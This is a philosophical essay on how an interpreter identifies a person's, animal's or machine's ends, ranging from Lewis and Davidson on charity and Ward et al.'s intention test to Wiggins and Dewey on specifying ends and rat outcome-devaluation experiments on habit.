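In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what his body would do in other circumstances. We then have to find his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis requires the solution to make Karl's behaviour serve his desires given his beliefs. This requirement alone rules out very little, so the choice between solutions depends mostly on Lewis's own principle of charity, which says that Karl should believe and want roughly what we would if we had lived his life.

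Unlike Davidson's principle, this one doesn't favour true beliefs. If everyone Karl trusts has told him the well is poisoned, he should believe it even if it's false, and we should interpret his long walk to the river as a way to get safe water. The same goes for desires, since a man who grew up hungry may reasonably want a full larder more than his interpreter does.

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis added that some ends are too odd to assign without special evidence. He contrasts wanting a long life with wanting a long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case one wants a life lasting an even number of weeks. The two desires would lead an agent to behave the same way in nearly every case. An interpreter still ought to assign the ordinary one, because a bias towards such desires is part of what we mean by having desires.

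Lewis also requires that Karl's beliefs normally show in what Karl is disposed to say, but found it difficult to state a matching principle for desires. This isn't surprising, since people often want things they would never admit to or have not put into words.

Lewis uses the interpreter only to make the problem vivid. He is asking how the physical facts *determine* what Karl wants, whether or not anyone interprets him. His constraints define what a desire is, and Karl's desires are then there to be discovered. Lewis is therefore less willing than Davidson to accept ties between rival interpretations. If two very different interpretations met all the known constraints perfectly, he would conclude that philosophers had not yet found all the constraints.

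Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, says he had stated the original problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind. A state can count as a desire because of what states of that type usually do in other people, even if it does something else in this person. So Nora could intend to finish her novel even if the intention doesn't get her to her desk, provided that she is in the kind of state that gets most writers to theirs. This would separate her end from her own conduct and even from some of her own dispositions, but not from the conduct of people in general. An interpreter would also need to be able to tell that she is in the same state as those writers, which her friend can't do.

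### Does charity hide mistakes?

If interpreters assume that people are rational, they may explain away the failures they are trying to find. Stich raises this objection against Dennett with the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives a customer two cents too little in change. An interpreter determined to find the boy rational would have to conclude that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that he is a cheat. The obvious explanation is that he isn't yet very good at sums. Ends raise the same difficulty. Smith knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but after staring at a bar for a minute, he buys it and eats it. An interpreter who assumes that agents want only what they ought to want can't say that Smith wanted the chocolate.

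Dennett allows for some irrationality. The interpreter starts by assuming perfect rationality and "revises downward as circumstances dictate". This advice is sensible, but it leaves open when to revise the agent's rationality rather than her ends, and the interpretation of Nora's case depends on that choice.

Davidson replies more generally that we can recognise an error only against a background of success. We can say that the boy subtracted wrongly only because he was plainly trying to give change, knew what the coins were and got most of the steps right. If he had handed over a leaf, we wouldn't know what to call his mistake. Davidson makes the same point with a case from Freud. A man in a park trips on a branch and throws it into a hedge. On the tram home he thinks that the branch may be sticking out and could hurt somebody, so he gets off, walks back and returns it to the path. Suppose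 he also thinks that, everything considered, going back isn't worth the trouble. His action is then irrational by his own standards. But to see this, we first have to recognise that he is trying to protect passers-by, which we do by making sense of his actions.

This is a good answer to the charge that charity makes irrationality undetectable. It shows that an agent can't be wrong about everything, but not where she is wrong. Davidson's man is also an easy case, because he takes the means to his end, and we can see the end in his walk back to the park. Nora's supposed irrationality, by contrast, is that she doesn't take the means.

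Stich's description of how people really interpret each other suggests a better guide. They imagine themselves in the other person's position, knowing that they aren't perfectly rational themselves. He imagines Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. Otto says that he had memorised the instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. We start to suspect a hidden motive because nobody can imagine making that mistake, whereas we accept the boy's mistake at once because anybody might make it. By this standard, Nora's friend doesn't need to look for a secret end behind the mornings, because putting off a difficult task is among the most familiar failings, although losing interest in a project without admitting it is familiar too.

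### Telling an end from a side effect

An interpreter who has a good idea of an agent's beliefs still has to decide which results of an action the agent intended. Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* discusses two bombers who both want to help win a war. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school so that the children's deaths will frighten the enemy into surrendering. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant next to a school. He is troubled that the children will die, but decides that destroying the plant outweighs their deaths. Both men know that their bombs will kill the children, but only Terror Bomber intends it.

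Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test of which outcomes an agent intends, designed for machines as well as people. An agent intends an outcome of her action if another action would be just as good for her once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if something else were going to destroy the car.

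To apply the test to the bombers, suppose that each man gains 10 if his plan works and loses 3 by flying the mission. Both regret the children's deaths equally, so each loses 2 if the children die. Each could instead stay at the base.

| | Flies the mission | Stays | Stays, but the children die anyway | Stays, but the plant is destroyed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terror Bomber | 10 − 3 − 2 = 5 | 0 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 |
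| Strategic Bomber | 10 − 3 − 2 = 5 | 0 | −2 | 10 |

If the children were going to die anyway, Terror Bomber would do better to stay at home, since the enemy would surrender without his taking any risk. Strategic Bomber would still need to fly. So the deaths are a means for Terror Bomber and a side effect for Strategic Bomber, even though neither welcomes them.

Jonathan Bennett objected that Terror Bomber strictly needs the children only to seem dead until the war is over. The test still counts their deaths as intended because, as things stand, guaranteeing their deaths would make them seem dead and so give him everything he needs. The test also counts the appearance of death as intended, along with every other step leading to the surrender.

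The formal definition by Ward and colleagues compares expected utilities:

> EU(what the agent does) ≤ EU(an alternative, with the outcomes *Y* fixed as they would have been)

The agent intends the outcomes in *Y* if this condition holds for *Y* and would not hold for any smaller set. The definition uses a set because people can have several reasons at once. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction. Each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs her 3, so donating is worth 9. If she kept her money and got one of the benefits anyway, she would have only 4, and with two she would have 8. With all three she would have 12, so she intends all three. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which also comes with the donation, because the set passes the test without it. The full definition also fixes outcomes only in circumstances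 where the agent's choice affects them, so that nobody intends what would have happened by luck.

The utilities in the definition depend on what the agent believes. If Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle, he has not killed him intentionally. The test therefore can't replace charity, because an interpreter needs to know the agent's beliefs and values before applying it. Ward and colleagues also give a version that needs only behaviour, in which the interpreter guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always chooses the best option, however the circumstances change, and changes course only when it gains by doing so. Real people often don't meet these conditions. For example, a man who waters his garden every evening to keep the plants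 alive may do it out of habit even when it rains.

Bratman describes a similar experiment that depends less on perfect rationality. Suppose each bomber is considering a troop movement that would be useful in itself but would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. Terror Bomber has to reject the movement as long as he keeps his plan, but Strategic Bomber's plan gives him no such reason to reject it.

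Nora's friend could use the test to find out why Nora reads the news. Suppose Nora's laptop is away for repair, so she can't write. If she has been reading the news to avoid writing, she now has no more reason to read it than to stay in bed. If she enjoys the news, she will read it as usual. But the test, like Anscombe's question "why?", reveals only the ends of things Nora is already doing.

### Reading an end from a failed attempt

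Observers can often tell what somebody was trying to do even if they never see it done. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995), the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff tested this on forty 18-month-olds with five simple toys, including a small dumbbell that came apart when somebody pulled its ends. One group watched an adult use each toy successfully. Another saw the adult only try and fail, for instance by letting a hand slip off the end of the dumbbell. One control group watched the adult handle the toys without trying to do anything in particular, and a second saw no demonstration.

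When given the toys, the children who had seen only failures completed about four of the five actions on average, as many as those who had seen the actions succeed. Children in the control groups completed fewer than two. The children who had seen only failures had never seen the dumbbell come apart, so they can't have been copying what the adult did. In a second experiment, with 60 children, either a person or a mechanical device with pincers made the same slipping movement. The children were about six times as likely to pull the dumbbell apart after watching the person as after watching the device.

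Later studies repeated the main finding, but researchers disagreed about its explanation. Francesca Bellagamba and Michael Tomasello found in 1999 that 18-month-olds completed failed actions and 12-month-olds did not, although Mark Nielsen reported in 2009 that 12-month-olds could too. Susan Johnson and colleagues found in 2001 that 15-month-olds would complete the failed attempts of an orangutan puppet, so the agent needn't be human. But Chi-Tai Huang, Cecilia Heyes and Tony Charman showed in 2002 that toddlers produced about as many of the actions as after watching failed attempts when they saw only how the toys looked before and after, or saw an adult move the relevant parts close together. The failed attempts may have helped some children by drawing their attention to what the toys could do, not to what the adult wanted. Meltzoff's experiments show that very young children can produce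 the right result after seeing a failure, but not that they do it by thinking about ends.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a computer model of how an observer could infer an agent's goals from its actions. The modeled agent looks only a limited number of steps ahead, acts on its partial plan, and then plans again. Earlier models usually assumed that agents know the best route to their goals and occasionally make mistakes. The observer simulates many of these limited planners with different goals and gives more weight to those whose plans match what the agent does.

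In one puzzle, an agent in a maze wants one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. The agent uses its only key on a door that lies on the way to the blue gem, and then can't get through the next one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a short-sighted planner would open that door 60% of the time if it wanted the blue gem, and 5% of the time if it wanted either of the others. If all three goals were equally likely at first, the chance that it wants the blue gem is now 60/70, or about 86%. A planner that could see the whole maze would rarely use its key there if it wanted the blue gem, say 1% of the time. If the 5% figures stay the same, the chance that it wants the blue gem falls to 1/11, or about 9%. The same action can therefore lead an observer to opposite conclusions about the agent's goal, depending on how the observer assumes the agent plans.

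Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the model's guesses with those of eight people who watched ten routes, six of them inefficient or failed. The model's guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the people's, compared with 0.51 for a model of the older kind. A sample of eight shows little about people in general, but the gap is large. Across a bigger set of gem puzzles, the new model ranked the right goal first 74% of the time. A version of the older model that was given all the routes in advance reached 80% by the later part of each route, so the new model's advantage was more in matching human judgments and needing less computation than in accuracy.

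The 2020 model started with a fixed set of possible goals. Zhi-Xuan and other colleagues largely removed this limit in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), in which an observer guesses what word someone is spelling with lettered blocks by generating candidates from the letters already in place. Arwa Alanqary and colleagues had added other kinds of mistake in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), such as confusing the goal with something similar or fumbling an action. In a 2023 paper on "latent inference budgets", Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues used an agent's behaviour to estimate how far ahead it plans, instead of fixing this beforehand.

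All these observers rely on much background knowledge. They assume that the agent wants something fairly ordinary that the situation makes possible, that she sees her surroundings much as they do, and that her mistakes are of a kind they recognise. They also assume that she is trying. The hand slipping off the dumbbell and the key in the wrong door are both steps towards the agent's end, so they narrow down what it could be. Such an observer would learn much more about Nora's end from watching her write a bad chapter than from watching her read the newspaper.

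## Is an end fully settled before its means are chosen?

People often start pursuing an end with only a rough idea of what it is. Nora may have resolved to write a novel without knowing what it would be about, and she might find out only by writing it. Observers who infer an agent's goal from its actions, however, usually assume the agent has a definite goal. In the maze puzzle, the agent wants one of three gems before it moves, and the observer only has to work out which one. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes even more, because a reward function gives a number to every action in every situation. Korsgaard and Finlay disagree about whether anyone can refuse the means, but both discuss agents who already know what they are after.

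### What Aristotle's doctor deliberates about

Aristotle gives the classic statement of the usual view in the *Nicomachean Ethics*: "We deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. They assume the end and consider how to reach it.

"Means" here translates a Greek phrase for things that are "toward" an end, or contribute to it. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, Wiggins (1980) argues that this phrase covers two relations. Some things, such as a cloak that helps a cold person get warm or a drug that helps relieve pain, contribute by causing a result that we could describe without mentioning them. Others, called constituent means, contribute to an end by being part of it. On Wiggins's reading, deliberating about what contributes to an end therefore includes working out what would count as achieving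 it.

Suppose the doctor's patient is an old man with a bad hip. She has no doubt that she should heal him, but she still has to decide whether healing him means making him comfortable in his armchair or getting him back up the hill to his vegetable garden. Until she decides, she can't choose between tablets and surgery.

Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, argues that Aristotle meant it when he denied that we deliberate about ends. If working out what counts as the end is a way of deliberating about what contributes to it, there is hardly anything left for "deliberating about the end" to mean, and Aristotle would have had no reason to deny that we do it. Cammack also points out that Aristotle describes his own inquiries into happiness with verbs such as "consider", "examine" and "define", but never with the verb for deliberating. He keeps that verb for things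 in our power, and on Cammack's reading our ends come from nature, not from individual choice. Aurel Kolnai took nearly the opposite view in *Deliberation is of Ends*, and Cammack cites him for the idea that ends are all we choose.

Cammack's points about Aristotle's vocabulary are strong, but they bear less on how people come to have definite ends. Cammack allows that people can reason about their ends, and perhaps specify them, in ways that Aristotle would not have called deliberation. So Wiggins could be wrong about Aristotle and still be right that many ends are too vague to act on until the agent has thought about them further.

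### Planning a holiday

Wiggins's examples of such ends include an interesting holiday and a good life. Suppose Ruth decides to have a good holiday in August. She can't look for the best flight or hotel yet, because she doesn't know what she would count as a good holiday. She considers a walking tour, and likes the idea of the hills but not of sleeping in a different bed every night. A beach would be restful, but she would get bored. She settles on a week in one village with mountains behind it.

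In doing this, Ruth has chosen constituent means. Walking in the mountains would be what her good holiday consisted of, rather than something that produced it as a separate result, the way a drug produces relief. Now that she has chosen the village, she has an ordinary problem about means, such as which train to take. If the village has no station and she can't drive, she may have to rethink what kind of holiday she wants. Wiggins expects people to go back and forth like this, and thinks that specifying the end well is usually harder than finding the means to it.

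The same goes for a good life. A man who wonders whether to have children is usually asking whether a life spent bringing them up would be a good one, not whether they would cause him to have a good life in the way vitamins might cause good health.

This makes it harder for an observer to list the means to someone's end and then check which of them she takes. O'Connell (2024) argues that what counts as a means depends on how the agent conceives of her end, including what she thinks is good about it. A cheap package tour is a means to having a holiday, but whether it is a means to what Ruth wants depends on why she wants one.

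### When is a new end a version of the old one?

In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, Richardson (1994) extends this idea to ends that people pursue for their own sake. For Richardson, specifying an end means adding relevant detail to it, such as where, when, how or with whom to pursue it, so that anything that achieves the more specific end also achieves the original. For example, a good holiday in the mountains is a specification of a good holiday, but earning more money is not, even if it would help pay for one.

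This definition helps separate specifying an end from replacing it. If Nora decides that her novel will be a short one about her aunt, she has specified her end, because anybody who finishes a short novel about an aunt has finished a novel. If she decides that a dozen long letters to a friend will do, she has replaced it, even if she still calls the letters her novel. Tenenbaum suggested that a philosophy chair who won't take the means to hiring a logician must revise her end to *trying* to hire one. By Richardson's definition, that is also a replacement, since she could try and fail.

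Some choices between specifications may seem arbitrary. Crifasi (1998), in *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, objects that on Wiggins's reading the virtues are all parts of happiness and serve nothing higher, so there is no common end to appeal to when they conflict. Richardson had answered a similar worry in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, by arguing that one specification is better than another if it makes the agent's ends fit together better. Suppose Ruth also wants to see more of her brother and to stop flying. Both ends favour a village that he can reach by train, and neither has to be a higher end than having a good holiday.

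Her other ends may still leave several options open. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, discusses a man who wants aerobic exercise and could run two miles or ride a stationary bicycle. He can ask which is easier on his knees, which takes less time and whether the bicycle will disturb the neighbours. If none of this decides it, Schmidtz says, he should just pick one. If he then picks the run, an observer who knew all his ends that morning could not have predicted that running two miles would become one of them.

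Specification also gives people a way to make failure look like success. If it rains all week and Ruth never leaves her room, she may say that she really wanted a rest. A rest is one kind of good holiday, so it fits the definition. But she chose the village for its mountains, and the wish for a rest has appeared only now that she can't go up them. Her friends should give more weight to what she said before she knew about the weather.

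### Dewey on the cost of an end

Richardson is mainly concerned with adding detail to an end. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), the American philosopher John Dewey argued that we also can't sensibly decide how much an end is worth until we know what it will take to achieve it. He retold Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, and the owners touch the roasted pigs, lick their scorched fingers and like the taste. After that, whenever they want pork, they shut pigs in a house and burn it down. Dewey argued that this would not be ridiculous if the value of an end had nothing to do with the means.

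The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that, for Dewey, people lack a complete conception of an end until they know the whole course of action that leads to it. In its example, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. She could cross on a log, but the log is narrow, her balance is bad, and a hungry-looking bear is on the other side, so getting to the lake no longer seems so attractive.

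This shows that it would be foolish to hold on to an end no matter what it requires, but not that the end was indefinite to start with. The woman knew what would count as getting to the lake, and she gave up that end when she saw the ditch. Lamb's villagers also know exactly what they want for dinner.

Another of the encyclopedia's examples supports Dewey better. A man needs a suit for job interviews, and he usually cares more about price and durability than style. Perhaps he should pay more for style this time, because he needs to make a good impression. Or perhaps durability hardly matters, because he will wear the suit only until he gets a job and can afford a better one. Dewey thinks the man can't tell how much weight to give each quality until he sees them combined in actual suits and thinks about how he will use the suit. If so, someone who knew all his earlier priorities still couldn't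 have said which suit he wanted, because he didn't yet want a particular one.

### Care for the means

Dewey also thought that people's conduct shows what they value. In a sentence McDonald quotes in *Dewey's Theory of Values*, Dewey writes that we can tell how much someone values an end from "the care he devotes to obtaining and using the means" it requires, not from how precious he says it is.

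Dewey measures how much people value an end by the care they take over the means, not the money they spend, so his measure isn't unfair to people who can't afford the means. Suppose a rich father pays for his daughter's violin lessons by standing order and never asks how they are going. A poor mother can't pay for lessons, so she borrows a violin, asks at the school about free tuition and sits with her son while he practises. She spends much less than the rich father but takes far more care, so Dewey's measure correctly implies that she values her child's learning more.

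The measure does worse with someone who has no means at all. Suppose a woman's government won't let her leave the country to join her brother, no office will accept her application, and she knows nobody who could help. She has no means to devote care to, so the measure implies that joining him is worth nothing to her. Dewey could answer that she may be keeping her passport valid and watching for a change in the law. If she is, she still has the end, and her care shows it. But she may have concluded, correctly, that nothing she does will make any difference. Then she is like the mourner who wants her husband back. She no longer aims to join her brother, but she may value joining him more than anything she is pursuing.

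Ends also differ in how much care they need. A man may spend an hour a day on his roses and hardly a minute on keeping his wife alive, because she is healthy and the roses have greenfly. An observer can learn something from the care he takes only by comparing it with the care each end needs.

None of this helps Nora much. She has free mornings and her novel needs that time, so the little care she gives to writing is good evidence that she isn't pursuing the novel very seriously, but weaker evidence of how much it matters to her.

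### Ends adopted for the sake of pursuing them

People usually explain an activity by the end it serves, but sometimes the activity explains why someone has that end. Frankfurt (2009), in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, begins with the familiar account that a means gets its value from some end outside it, then argues that final ends are useful too, because without them people would have nothing worthwhile to do. Someone choosing a final end should therefore consider what her life would be like while she pursued it, as well as how good it would be to achieve it. An end with a modest result could be a better choice than a grander one if pursuing it would keep her absorbed.

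Suppose a woman who has just retired decides to restore an old wooden boat because she wants some demanding work. A neighbour offers to sell her a restored boat for less than she would spend on varnish, and she refuses. Her end is more accurately described as restoring the boat herself than as having a restored boat. The work is therefore a constituent means, and buying a boat was never a way to achieve her end. An observer might instead conclude from her refusal that she doesn't really want a restored boat. The test that Ward and colleagues propose seems to support that conclusion, since guaranteeing her the boat wouldn't make her willing to stop work. But she plainly aims to get this hull watertight, and she would be upset if it sank.

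Schmidtz distinguishes the reasons for *choosing* an end from the reasons for *pursuing* it. On this distinction, she could take up the boat to give herself something to do without the boat being only a means to keeping busy. In his main example, a teenager called Kate has no idea what to do with her life but badly wants to settle on a career. She decides to become a surgeon, and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls the end of settling on a career *maieutic*, from the Greek for midwifery, because people achieve it by coming to have other ends.

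Once Kate has settled on surgery, she has achieved the end she had as a teenager and no longer pursues it. She may still value having a career, just as Schmidtz values his car when it is safely parked. He would pursue the car only if the brake failed and it rolled down the hill. If Kate had instead wanted to be a surgeon only for the prestige, she would have no reason to go on once she stopped caring about prestige.

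A critic could say that Kate must still be driven by her wish to have a career. Schmidtz accepts that this is true of some people, but treats it as a question for psychology. He may have cultivated his own love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, and he thinks it would be odd to conclude that he could not want to write after he retired. This seems right, so how someone came to have an end doesn't show whether she now pursues it for its own sake. A better test would be whether she carries on when it no longer brings her what she originally hoped for.

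Frankfurt's own view of love raises a difficulty about adopting ends in this way. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he holds that final ends come from what people love, which is not up to them. On this view, the retired woman can't simply decide to care about the boat, though she can decide to buy a hull and some sandpaper. Moran (2007), in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, replies that very little is under anyone's immediate control in that sense. He manages to get to work most days, but he can't make it happen just by deciding to. The woman could likewise start on the boat and find after a month that she cares about it. If she never does, her attempt to give herself a final end will have failed.

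### What has to be there first

Ruth's week in the village could go exactly as planned and still be miserable. She would not then say she had got what she was after. So her original end did not simply turn into the end of spending a week there. She kept it as a standard that the village could fail to meet.

Ruth's end must have had some content from the start, or she would have had nothing to specify. If "a good holiday" had meant nothing definite to her in June, any way of spending the week would have suited her as well as the mountains, and she would have had no grounds for rejecting the beach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey similarly concedes that people who deliberate must hold some things dear without questioning them at the time, although they may question them later.

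*Instrumental Normativity and the Practicable Good* (2018) goes further than Dewey and argues that the standards by which people judge their ends can also grow as people pursue those ends. Friendship is a plausible example. A young man may think that being a good friend requires only loyalty, then learn from looking after someone who is ill that it also takes tact. But he must already have had some idea of friendship to see that tact was part of it and not just a useful skill for looking after the sick.

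This reply preserves the weakest kind of independence, even where the means are parts of the end. Ruth had a good holiday as her end before she chose any of its parts, and she would have had the same end if she had chosen to go sailing. The more specific end she had by July is different, because nobody could say what it was without mentioning the village and the walking. The reply does not support the stronger claims that someone could have an end without doing anything towards it, or without any tendency to. A travel critic may have a very exact idea of a good holiday but not have one as an end, because she has no intention of taking one.

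Nora's friend may therefore be asking too much by trying to find out exactly what Nora was aiming at in January. If Nora had resolved only to write a novel, there may be no answer to whether she meant the one about her aunt, though a cookery book would certainly not have counted. The friend could suggest some plots and see which ones Nora turns down. If Nora has firm views about them, she has probably been thinking about the book, and may have spent some of the idle mornings working out what to write. If any plot would do, she may want to be a novelist more than she wants to write a novel.

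## How are the ends of animals and simple machines identified?

Unlike Nora, a cat or a torpedo can't turn down a plot or explain why it prefers another, so an observer has to work out its ends, if it has any, from how it behaves. In the 1940s some scientists hoped to define purpose without mentioning minds, so that one definition would cover both animals and machines.

### Purpose as feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to another object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition. Although a clock's maker had a purpose, the clock itself doesn't behave purposefully, because its hands aren't moving towards any final condition. The definition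 grew out of war work in which Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*).

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow were most interested in behaviour that depends on negative feedback. A device with negative feedback repeatedly detects the gap between its present state and the goal and acts to reduce it. For example, a target-seeking torpedo turns when the ship it is chasing turns. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for this, so signals from the frog can set off the strike but not correct it. A cat chasing a mouse does something more complicated, because it runs towards where the mouse will be.

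Feedback can also fail when a machine overcorrects, swinging further and further to each side until it misses its target. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed that patients with disease of the cerebellum do much the same when they lift a glass of water, and spill it. It is still clear what these patients are trying to do, because all their errors occur in getting the glass to the mouth.

Later philosophers made the idea more exact by looking for two features, as Tugby (2024) explains in *The property of goal-directedness*. Behaviour is *plastic* if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances along the way. A falcon finds its prey from anywhere in a field, and changes course when the prey runs. To identify the falcon's end, an observer looks for the outcome that stays the same while the route varies. This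 requires the end to be independent of any particular means, which is the weakest kind of independence.

A ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom from wherever somebody pushes it. Ernest Nagel excluded the ball by requiring that the parts of a goal-directed system can vary independently. A steam engine's governor, for example, has arms that spread as the engine speeds up and cut off some of the steam. If somebody disconnected the governor, the engine could run at any speed with the arms in any position. The forces on the ball can't vary independently, because the laws of motion link them. Others instead say the ball has a goal to a very small degree. According to Tugby's *Teleology* (2024), Rosenblueth and Wiener came to accept even a magnetic compass as purposeful.

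### The cat at the empty mousehole

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the 1943 definition in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, begins by complaining that Taylor objected to almost everything in their paper. One of his minor objections was that they define behaviour so broadly that a motionless object "behaves" whenever things move around it.

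Taylor's more serious objection was that the goal may not exist. Chemists can spend years looking for an element that doesn't exist. No signals from it can reach them, and they will never stand in any relation to it in time or space. Taylor thought that purposeful behaviour requires a desire and a belief, in a broad sense of both words. This covers the chemists, but on this account purpose can't be defined by behaviour alone.

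Israel Scheffler added a second difficulty in *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963). A cat crouches in front of a mousehole with no mouse in it. We might say that the cat is after a mouse because crouching like this has led to mice before, but it would go for a bowl of cream instead if somebody put one down. Its crouching could be the first step towards either, and since neither turns up, its behaviour doesn't show which one it is waiting for.

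Tugby doubts that we can solve this problem by defining the cat's end in terms of what it would do, such as pounce if a mouse appeared. Suppose that whenever a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would offer the cat salmon, which it much prefers. Then the cat would not catch the mouse, although it is waiting for one now. We could add "unless something interferes", but we can't list everything that might interfere. If we just mean anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, the definition becomes trivial. The dispositional definition of desire has the same problem with its qualification "other things being equal".

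Another repair, suggested by Fred Adams, is to say that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal, as a thermostat's dial setting represents a temperature. The setting is there even if the room never warms up. *Teleology* raises the objection that a thermostat has no mind and so can't literally represent anything. Even if it can, somebody has to work out what the setting represents, just as an observer of Alice's poker algorithm had to work out which quantity was her chance of winning.

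Scheffler's point about the cream is weaker than it looks, however, because the cat's readiness to run to a bowl of cream shows that it likes cream, not that it is crouching at the hole to get some. To find out why it is crouching there, we could change things that should matter only if it is waiting for a mouse. We could block the hole, let the cat see the mouse leave by the back door, or feed it mice until it lost interest. If it then wandered off, it was probably waiting for a mouse. If it stayed whatever we did, it may have been crouching there out of habit. Such tests can provide good evidence, but they don't yield a definition, since the owner with the salmon could still spoil any single trial.

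### Making the food unattractive

Psychologists have run this kind of experiment on rats since about 1980. A hungry rat that presses a lever and gets food seems to be pressing in order to get it. But learning may only have stamped in a tendency to press whenever the rat is near the lever, with the food as the cause of the tendency but not something the rat is now after. Both accounts predict that the rat will press. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson separated them in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), using what psychologists call an outcome devaluation test:

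1. **Training.** A hungry rat learns to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. **Devaluation.** The experimenter takes the lever away and gives the rat pellets, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few rounds the rat stops eating the pellets. Rats in a comparison group get the same pellets and injections, but far enough apart that they don't connect the two.
3. **Test.** The lever comes back, but pressing it no longer produces anything.

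The last step, withholding pellets during the test, matters most. If pellets arrived, the rat could learn directly that pressing now brings something nasty, and even a stamped-in tendency to press would fade. Without them, the rat can press less only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad.

Rats that had become ill after eating the pellets pressed less than the comparison group. While some rats were pressing for one food, Adams and Dickinson also gave them a second food that required no pressing. Pairing the earned food with illness reduced pressing more than pairing the free food with illness did, so the illness had not simply made the rats sluggish.

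Pressing did not fall to zero. Dickinson, quoted in the lecture slides *minor action puzzle*, recalls "some residual responding" that devaluation did not affect, which he and his colleagues guessed was habitual. A single rat may therefore be pressing partly to get the pellets and partly out of habit, with no end.

### When the means outlast the end

In 1982 Adams varied the amount of training. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back after devaluation, as before. Rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as the comparison group, although they too had learned to refuse the pellets.

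The finding doesn't always hold. López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite a 2002 study by Colwill and Triola in which rats remained sensitive to the value of the food after long training. Dickinson had already argued in *Actions and Habits* (1985) that the number of presses doesn't itself make rats insensitive to the food's value. A well-trained rat presses at a high and steady rate, so it never finds out what happens when it presses less, and it loses track of the connection between pressing and food.

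If that is right, a schedule that hides the connection should produce habits sooner. Suppose one rat gets a pellet for every twenty presses on average, so pressing twice as fast earns it twice as much food. Another gets a pellet for its first press after each minute or so, so pressing thirty times a minute earns it hardly more than pressing five times. In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found that devaluation reduced pressing in rats trained on the first kind of schedule but not in rats trained on the second.

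This reverses the problem with Nora. Her friend wonders whether an end can survive when the means have stopped, whereas the rat that has made 500 presses continues the means after it has lost the end. The rat doesn't violate the instrumental principle, because it isn't neglecting any step towards something it wants. But someone who judged what it wants by its pressing would conclude that it wants the pellets, and would be puzzled to see it leave them in the tray.

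Before anyone spoiled its food, this rat wanted pellets, and pressing got them. Yet if Dickinson is right, it had already stopped pressing *for* pellets, and the illness only revealed this. So an agent can want an outcome, regularly do what produces it, and still not be doing it to get that outcome. Davidson's man, who wanted to lose weight but exercised only to please his doctor, was in a similar position, though he had another end and the rat may have had none. Nora's mornings with the news could be like this. If she would pick up her phone even on a day when she found the news tedious and upsetting, her habit is poor evidence that she prefers the news to her novel.

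But a rat that keeps pressing isn't always acting out of habit. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained rats while they were hungry and tested them when they were much less hungry. The rats pressed just as much, unless they had previously eaten the pellets without being hungry. A rat that has only eaten pellets when hungry seems not to know that they are less good when it isn't. It is still pressing for food, but it is wrong about how much it would enjoy it. Kőszegi and Rabin warned about this kind of mistake, and here the experimenter can correct it by feeding the rat pellets when it isn't hungry.

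### Looking for the same effect in people

The effect of long training has been surprisingly hard to find in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty had people press buttons for sweets or savoury snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. People who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but people who had trained for three days did not. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), by Sanne de Wit and colleagues, reports five failed attempts to produce habits by giving people more training. Four laboratories then ran a joint experiment, which Eva Pool and colleagues published in 2022, and found no overall effect of the amount of training. An unplanned analysis suggested that training made less anxious people more habitual, while more anxious people were habitual from the start.

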